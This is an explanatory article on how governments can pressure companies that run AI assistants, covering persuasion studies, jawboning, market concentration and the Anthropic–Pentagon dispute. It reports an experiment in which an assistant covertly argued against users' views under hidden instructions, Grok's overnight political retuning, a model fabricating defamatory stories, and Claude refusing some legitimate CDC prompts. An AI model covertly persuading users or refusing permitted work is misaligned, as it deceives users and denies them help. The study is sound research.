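# Government leverage over the companies that provide AI assistants

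## What government leverage over an AI assistant means

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks for its users. The provider is the company that trains or operates the assistant and decides how it behaves. Government leverage is a state's ability to make the consequences of refusal serious enough that a provider does what it would not otherwise do. The consequence might be a fine, a lost contract, a blocked product launch, or an investigation that takes up a year of the company's lawyers' time.

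A handful of companies run the assistants that most people use. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, more than 100 million of them paying, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Many people use both, so the totals cannot be added. A government that can influence either company can affect what hundreds of millions of people read without addressing them directly.

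The European Union's AI Act applies the word "provider" both to a company that develops a model and to one that sells somebody else's model under its own name. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) prefer to separate the two roles in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. The separation is useful for judging government pressure because a demand that changes the underlying model can reach every product built on it, while a demand on a reseller reaches only that reseller's customers.

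### How a provider shapes answers

In training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, so the choice of text affects which facts and opinions it reproduces. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, including its tone, its refusals and its political lean. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Many assistants also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find.

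The July 2025 change to Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how fast a provider can use these controls. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which recounts the episode, identifies fine-tuning as the most likely cause of Grok's political shift. The push came from Musk, and Brookings reports no official asking for it, but an owner under government pressure could make the same kind of change just as quickly.

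### What a government may want

The most obvious reason for a government to use leverage over an AI assistant is to change its answers. The Trump administration's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", for instance, seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". A government may also want to influence who gets the assistant, by having the company hold back a release, exclude foreigners, or serve the government's own agencies first.

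Armed forces and intelligence services may want a provider to lift its limits on use. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over such limits before the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a decision Gregory describes in *From oversight to coercion*. In an April poll reported by the American Enterprise Institute, 77 percent of 1,000 Americans were at least somewhat concerned about officials pressing technology companies for unrestricted access to their products. The question mentioned mass surveillance, which probably raised the number.

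Police and security agencies may want user data, since people tell assistants about their health, politics and plans. A government may also want a company's leaders to keep quiet. Their silence is hard to interpret, because an executive who says nothing may have received a warning or may just see no benefit in arguing.

Governments have ordinary, defensible reasons for some of these wishes. Assistants can give dangerous instructions or encourage self-harm. They also invent things, as when Google's model Gemma fabricated defamatory stories about Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Dutch data protection authority warned that several chatbots tilted towards far-left and far-right parties when asked for voting advice. A regulator who ignored that would be failing at the job. But an official who only wants kinder answers about the president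 can use the same powers, and often the same language of safety and accuracy.

### How much control of answers is worth

Two studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether controlling an AI assistant's answers would let a government control opinion, and at first their findings seem to conflict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. In a separate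 test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government with enough leverage over such a company would share in that power.

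All of those participants had agreed to a persuasive conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. They built an assistant, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified assistant, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation on the same policy.

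Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but a more sensitive index of three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

Part of the explanation is that the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Even after the researchers added a news item and suggested topics to create openings, 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result. Among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained case. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the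 comparison group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

The evidence gives little support to the most common fear, that a government could have a provider add a line to the system prompt and shift a population's views without anyone noticing. Even a restrained instruction made users see the assistant as more biased, and it barely changed their opinions. A more forceful instruction would be easier to detect, because covert persuasion has to appear in the answers, which outsiders can test.

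That conclusion has limits. Velez and colleagues changed only the system prompt, and training a model further to persuade can make it more persuasive. Their main experiment covered one issue on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue. They also point out that a shift this small could matter in a close election.

A larger limit in assessing government pressure is that the assistant in the main experiment had to work the subject into the conversation. A government that wants to change the answer to a question people already ask doesn't need the assistant to do that. A side experiment by the same researchers is closer to this case. They gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with an assistant whose hidden instructions called for either a favourable view or a balanced one. Relative to the spread of opinion, the favourable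 version shifted views about half as much as the open conversation on basic income and about five times as much as the covert arguments, and part of the shift remained three weeks later. So a slanted answer on a subject already under discussion can matter much more than a slanted aside. Direct political questions are a small share of use, though still a lot of conversations on services of this size. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent.

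Most of what a government may want from a provider does not depend on persuading users. An assistant that declines to draft a protest leaflet denies someone help even if that person's beliefs stay the same, and a provider that hands a transcript to the police harms the user without changing any of the assistant's answers.

### Law, order, threat and anticipation

People use the word "pressure" for four situations that need separate treatment.

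A general law binds every company of a given kind. Under the EU's AI Act, as Kuenzler and Schmid explain in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, and providers of the most capable models must also test them and report incidents. A general law can still do harm. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two hypothetical rules, one requiring chatbots to withhold instructions for building weapons and the other requiring their political information to reflect diverse viewpoints. Both are general, but the second would make the state a judge of political balance. Even so, the text of a general law is public, and a company's competitors must follow it too.

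In a lawful order to one company, an official invokes a legal power against a named firm. The export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic in June 2026 took this form. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that they followed a warning from Amazon about jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get a model past its safeguards. Whether the legal power covers the order may be disputed, but there is an order that a court can examine.

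An official who makes an informal threat asks for something that no law requires and leaves the company to work out what could happen if it refuses. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank five presidents on antisemitism. He threatened a claim for deceptive business practices and demanded many internal documents. Lawyers use the term jawboning for this kind of informal pressure on a private company to change speech that officials may have no power to regulate directly. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier accepts that Bailey may enforce consumer-protection law but argues that he may not threaten to use it to change how a product ranks a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford adds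 that the legal rule matters little when companies would rather appease than fight.

People can disagree about whether a government action is a formal rule or a threat. The administration presents its conditions on federal AI purchases as a neutral standard for contractors. Lakier, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, thinks withholding money over outputs officials dislike looks like unconstitutional jawboning.

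Anticipatory compliance happens when a company changes its conduct to avoid pressure it expects, before any official has asked. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, observes that Bailey, with his letter, told every developer that one politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation. A fifth company, which had received no letter, would be complying in anticipation if it then trained its assistant to stop ranking presidents.

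Real cases are less clear-cut. By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had obtained what Axios calls nods from the government before releasing their strongest models widely. However, the administration described its new vetting rules as voluntary, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. The controls on Anthropic were a few weeks old, so the companies had reason to be cautious. But officials were already negotiating with them, so the case falls somewhere between anticipation and response.

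These distinctions affect what evidence an investigator can hope to find. Laws and orders are written down, and orders are dated and signed. The only evidence of a threat may be a letter, a hearing transcript or somebody's memory of a phone call, and if a company acts before the government asks it to, there may be no evidence.

### Three questions to answer separately

Anyone assessing a provider has to determine whether the government could pressure it, whether the government did, and whether the assistant changed as a result. A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the next.

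Government pressure does not always visibly change an assistant's answers. In 2025, after months of complaints from Washington about liberal bias, Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the results with a 2024 analysis. They found no evidence that the mainstream assistants, except for Grok, had become meaningfully more conservative. The quizzes are a crude measure (Grok moved right on one but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other), and the test predates the events of 2026. Even so, the results suggest that complaints alone are not good evidence that an assistant's answers have changed.

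An AI assistant's answers can also favour a government that never asked for anything. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found them significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict speech. Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Trump or King Charles but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. This is a problem for a Thai dissident, but it does not establish that the Thai government ever contacted Anthropic. The board leaves open whether design choices produced the pattern, which could also come from the models' training text.

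The third question is usually the hardest, even when the first two are easy to answer. After a Google executive told a Senate hearing that language models sometimes make things up, Senator Blackburn replied that Google should "shut it down". The next day Google disabled consumer access to Gemma. Jacob Mchangama, director of The Future of Free Speech, treats this as an example of officials pressing companies into censorship, and the timing gives his view some support. But Gemma had invented defamatory stories about real people, and a careful company might have withdrawn it for that reason without pressure from a senator.

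## Measuring how exposed a provider is

Whether a government could press a provider depends on what the company needs and whether officials can take it away. An assessor can study both before officials make any demand. Much of the evidence is public, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors what might hurt it. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market listing, told investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. Such a warning identifies a risk but not its size. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn that policy changes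 could affect them.

### Listing the dependencies

For each thing a provider depends on, the assessor should record who controls it, how fast a government can cut it off, what could replace it and how long that would take. The difference between the time needed to cut it off and the time needed to replace it matters most. However forcefully officials threaten to cut something off, the threat is weak if the company can find a substitute in a week, but it is serious if they can act in a day and the company needs two years to replace what it lost.

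The table applies this to a large American provider facing its own government. The speeds are rough judgements, and an assessor should replace them with the terms of the provider's contracts.

| Dependency | Who controls it | How fast a government can cut it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | The agencies that buy the assistant | Days | Private customers, if public sales are small |
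| Customers who sell to the government | The customers, who fear for their own contracts | Days to months | Customers with no public contracts |
| Cloud and chips | A few suppliers, which need export licences and public contracts themselves | Days by order, longer by persuasion | Another supplier, over months or years |
| Power and building permits | Utilities and local or state authorities | Slowly, and mostly for new sites | Sites elsewhere |
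| Investors | Funds and corporate partners | At the next funding round | Cash reserves, public markets |
| Foreign staff | Immigration and export authorities | Days to months | Local hiring, offices abroad |
| Foreign markets | The home government through export controls, host governments through bans | Days | Other countries, unless the home government closed the door |
| Share price | Traders reacting to officials | Minutes | Nothing directly |

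A provider can lose its government revenue almost at once. After President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the federal personnel office blocked access the same day, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But Trump gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to switch, which suggests they couldn't easily do without the products. An assessor should therefore also record what the government would lose if it stopped using the provider.

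Computing power is much harder to replace. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic incurs almost all its costs through three supply relationships. The largest is with Amazon. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon has committed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic. Google and Broadcom are due to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of additional capacity. No other supplier could provide that much within weeks.

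Amazon and Google also sell to the US military. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, his wording covered them both. The district court found that the law he relied on did not give him that power. If the ban had taken full effect, Anthropic could have lost its computing as well as its customers. A supplier like Amazon has a strong commercial reason to resist such an order, but it can also add to the pressure, as Amazon did with its warning before the June export controls.

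Export controls threaten foreign sales. In September 2026 the United States accounted for 19.5 percent of ChatGPT's web visits, 12.0 percent of Gemini's and 23.7 percent of Claude's, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Most visits therefore came from abroad, though the foreign share of revenue may be smaller because American customers may pay more. After the June controls, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a risk for investors. Export controls can also affect staff, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export even if the employee works in California.

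Officials can put pressure on a provider slowly through permits or quickly through its share price. A local authority that refuses a permit delays future capacity but leaves existing data centres running, so the refusal hurts most if the provider has already promised growth. A hostile post from a senior official requires no legal power and can lower the share price within minutes. The fall makes raising money more expensive and cuts the pay of staff who hold shares, but it can't remove managers who control the shareholder votes.

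### Counting the companies a government would have to press

To influence most of what people read, a government has to reach the companies with most of the users. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. The index runs from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

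If five firms have shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the squares of their shares are 3,600, 400, 100, 25 and 25, for an index of 4,150. The two largest firms cover 80 percent of use. Ten equal firms would each contribute 100, for an index of 1,000, and a government would need eight of them to cover the same 80 percent. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 2.4 in the first market and 10 in the second. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

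Measured shares are close to the invented ones. Momentic uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to compare worldwide web visits to the seven largest standalone assistants. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 56.6 percent of these visits, Gemini 24.7 percent, Claude 11.7 percent, DeepSeek 3.5 percent, Grok 1.9 percent, Perplexity 0.8 percent and Microsoft Copilot 0.7 percent. The squares of these shares add up to about 3,970. Statcounter (2026) instead counts how often assistants send people to other websites, and its shares for March 2026 give a far higher sum.

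| What the shares measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index | Firms needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 | 2 |
| Web visits worldwide, October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 5,580 | 2 |
| US web visits, October 2026 | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 4,460 | 3 |
| Referrals to websites, March 2026 | 78.2% | 8.7% | 2.9% | 6,250 | 2 |

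The choice of measure changes the result more than a year of competition did. Web visits are the better guide to how many conversations a government could affect, since a user can get a slanted answer without clicking on any link. But they miss a lot:

- **Phone apps.** App data from Apptopia, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, put ChatGPT at 45.3 percent and Gemini at 25.2 percent.
- **Assistants inside other products.** Momentic leaves out Meta AI where it runs inside Meta's own apps, and its figures miss most use of Copilot in Windows and of Gemini on Android. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) found Meta AI's worldwide app use growing nearly as fast as Claude's.
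- **Chinese assistants.** The ranking excludes Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, so the index says very little about China.
- **Business use.** Companies also build models into their own software through an API, a connection between programs. That business brings in about 45 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, and none of it appears as a visit to Claude's website.

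The index also counts companies separately even when one government has leverage over all of them. Six of the seven assistants belong to American companies, and those six drew 96.4 percent of the visits. The index fell by more than a quarter between October 2025 and October 2026, but the US government's leverage hardly changed because most of the share that ChatGPT lost went to Google and Anthropic.

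### What refusal costs

The next step is to estimate how much money a provider would lose by refusing a government's demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use provides unusually good figures for this.

Anthropic's growth has reduced the leverage the government gets from its contract with the company. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. That would have been about 1.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which the research firm Sacra estimated at $9 billion. Sacra's profile *Anthropic* gives revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.731 billion, $11.555 billion and $16.956 billion, a total of $33.2 billion. Nine months of the agreement would bring in at most $75 million, or about 0.23 percent of that total. At the third quarter's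 pace, the share falls to 0.15 percent.

Losing the contract was only part of the threat, because Hegseth also wanted the military's contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. The yearly cost of refusal then becomes

*cost = G + s × T*

where *G* is revenue from the government itself, *T* is revenue from customers who depend on the government, and *s* is the share of *T* that would leave. Anthropic put *s* at between 50 and 100 percent for defence contractors and related clients, and told the district court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue. Even if that means only $2 billion, it is twenty times the most the agreement could bring in over a year. It would be about 4 percent of 2026 revenue if the fourth quarter merely matched the third.

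Anthropic produced that estimate for a lawsuit in which a large number helped its case. Some evidence supports it. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But worried customers may stay, and a judge suspended the measures within a month, so nobody saw their full effect.

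Anthropic's later revenue doesn't settle the question. It more than tripled between the first and third quarters, but most of that growth came while the court's order was in force. Growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to Anthropic's models falling behind its rivals' in practical quality, so an assessor can't tell how much of the slowdown, if any, was due to the Pentagon.

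Losing customers does more financial damage to a provider with high fixed costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Anthropic has to pay for computing it has already ordered, while its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's computing commitments had reached $895.4 billion by early November and that it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If Anthropic lost $2 billion of yearly revenue and its costs stayed the same, its operating result would be $500 million worse each quarter, which would nearly double that loss.

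Anthropic could survive government pressure for a long time. It had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. But its commitments are almost seven times its cash, so it can meet them only if customers and investors stay confident in its growth. A government that frightens customers directly weakens that confidence.

The contract alone gave the government little leverage over Anthropic. The threat to the company's other customers gave it strong leverage, but Anthropic still refused. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain-risk designation in September, after the district court had largely sided with the company, and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. A provider planning for 2027 therefore can't count on the courts to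 protect its business with other customers.

### Whether concentration helps governments

People often assume that a concentrated market is easier for a government to control. That is partly right, depending on what the government wants.

Market concentration makes it much easier for officials to change the answer most users get. Suppose each company independently has an even chance of giving in, and officials need companies that account for at least 80 percent of use. In the five-firm market above, they need the largest firm plus either the second-largest or all three small ones, and the chance of that is about 28 percent. With ten equal firms, they need at least eight, and the chance is about 5 percent.

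If the government instead wants a service, such as a model without limits on military use, one willing company may be enough. The chance of finding at least one is 97 percent with five companies and 99.9 percent with ten, so concentration makes almost no difference.

Real companies don't decide independently. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had made "many changes" during talks with US officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). When a rival accepts the government's terms, the company that refuses loses business to it and looks unreasonable by comparison. A second company is therefore more likely to accept than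 the first was, which the simple calculation leaves out.

A large company can pay for years of litigation and do without a $200 million agreement that a start-up might need to survive, but it also has more that officials can threaten. Google has a search engine, a phone operating system and office software as well as Gemini, and a regulator who can't touch Gemini's answers may have power over one of the others. An assessor should therefore look at the whole corporate group, especially when the assistant is a small part of it.

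### When a government owns shares

A government can also become a part-owner. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation, and the government would hold it through a new public wealth vehicle without paying cash. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary, but OpenAI had first raised the idea more than a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Under the plan, other American AI companies would give the government similar stakes. A source cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government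 Stake in Firm* (2026) said Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake.

A reasonable argument for a government stake in AI companies is that the public could share in the gains if AI makes a few of them enormously rich. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* mentions a dividend for every American household as one option. The *FT* (2026) also reported that OpenAI wanted to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest in the company.

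The terms of a government's stake matter much more than its size when assessing a provider's exposure. A 5 percent holding of ordinary shares would normally carry 5 percent of the votes and of any dividends. It would not let officials appoint the managers, rewrite a system prompt, read users' conversations or take the model's weights without a separate agreement or a legal power. The U.S. government's 2025 holding of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat, while its single "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters.

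A large shareholding in Anthropic can carry little control. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A government that bought every publicly traded share would still have fewer votes than the founders on those matters. The filing also states that a trust elects most of the board, and that strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares with no ordinary votes.

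Even a non-voting stake changes the government's incentives. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether it limits the release of an OpenAI model. If a restriction cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government's stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The stake might protect OpenAI from heavy-handed officials, but it might also make them slow to stop a dangerous release, or quicker to restrict a rival that had given the government no stake.

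Gulf states own parts of American providers through state investment funds. Qatar's fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Small stakes like these give the investor a financial return but little formal control. If a foreign state also wanted a board seat or private technical information, the US government could review the deal and block it.

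A Gulf fund can decline to invest again, which matters a good deal to a private company that needs new money every year, but much less to Anthropic now that it has listed its shares and built up its cash. The government behind the fund may also control land, energy and permits for a provider's data centres in the region, so an assessor should consider the shareholding and the data centres together.

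## Pressure through government contracts

A government that buys an AI assistant can bargain over how it behaves, as any large customer can. This gives officials little power over what the provider does for other customers, because a company that dislikes the terms can sell elsewhere. Officials gain that power by making the company lose more than the contract if it refuses.

The mildest step is to add a contract term, which the provider can accept or decline by not bidding. An agency can also end an existing contract, and the provider loses that agency's money. A harsher step is to bar the provider from working with any agency, including those that were happy with the product. The harshest step is to extend the ban to the provider's other customers by telling companies that want government work to stop dealing with the provider.

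Between July 2025 and March 2026 the Trump administration tried all four.

### Terms about what a model says

The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

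Any careful buyer would want much of this. A benefits office needs accurate answers, and an image generator that changes the race of historical figures, one of the problems cited in the order, is inaccurate. But the order singles out one side's dogma and provides no test for neutrality. Two officials could disagree about whether the same answer on affirmative action is neutral, and a supplier may learn which view prevails only after it has signed the contract.

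The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Suppliers mostly have to provide documents, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, and instructions for users. They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask how the company trained the model, how it tested for bias and what other firms changed before reselling it. The order lets suppliers meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the agency the system prompt, and it discourages demands for model weights.

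If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model. A company that can't predict how officials will judge an answer therefore has a reason to train its model to avoid answers they might object to, which would be anticipatory compliance.

The order allows exceptions for national security systems, but the Pentagon has a similar rule of its own. Defense Secretary Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 in a strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The memo bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers (quoted in Defense One, 2026). According to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by a company that resells software to agencies, officials also had 90 days to create benchmarks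 for "model objectivity" and make them a primary purchasing criterion. A benchmark could change models more than a general principle does, because engineers can train a model to score well on it.

### Whether government terms reach the public's version

A provider can meet a government's terms without changing anyone else's assistant by writing a special system prompt for agencies or building a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov for national security users. It can also change the model it sells to everyone, which is simpler to maintain if other customers don't object.

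Agencies sometimes use the same version of a model as the public. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon's strategy includes deploying suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release, which makes separate versions harder to produce. A provider that wants a good objectivity score and has a month to deliver may find it easiest to train the public model for that score.

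There is little evidence that this has happened. The Brookings quizzes can't show whether it has, because they predate March 2026, the deadline for agencies to add the new terms to their buying policies. An assessor should ask the provider whether agencies and the public use the same weights.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

Hegseth's January memo also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Providers' usage policies often forbid uses that the law allows, and the clause would remove those limits for the military.

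The Pentagon had already made this demand of Anthropic. The fullest account is in the undisputed facts set out by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop all its usage limits.

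Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. This concession has received less attention than the later fight, but it suggests that contract negotiations can get a provider to concede a lot before anyone makes a threat.

Anthropic kept two limits on the military's use of Claude. It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a person deciding, because it thought Claude too unreliable for a task where mistakes kill people. It also refused mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it seems to. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

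From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged courteous emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The two sides were less courteous in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

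The distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the operation with Palantir, a contractor whose military software used Claude. Michael later wrote that an episode of this kind raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told officials that he had no objection to this use of Claude.

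### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government doesn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being unsafe. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president make companies give priority to orders needed for national defence.

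Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They were contradictory, but they worked well together as pressure. A company that can live without a contract can walk away, but invoking the Defense Production Act might have taken that option from Anthropic. It is unsettled whether the act could force a company to give up its usage limits or retrain a model. The Pentagon never tested this, but Anthropic had three days to decide how seriously to take the possibility.

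Trump posted his instruction to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. He also warned that if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and the ban on contractors doing business with the company. The dispute had been about two contract terms, but these measures excluded Anthropic from the whole federal government and threatened its private sales.

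Agencies moved quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies, the Treasury and the housing finance regulator announced they were ending all use of Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise it. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS" (on the president's instructions).

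OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that agreement as "safety theater". The agreement meant that the Pentagon would still have access to a leading model if it lost Anthropic as a supplier.

The formal paperwork followed the announcement. Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contractors' contracts.

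In September the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military select targets. Other officials had meanwhile built closer ties with the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work, and news outlets soon reported that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use it.

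### Two laws with different reach

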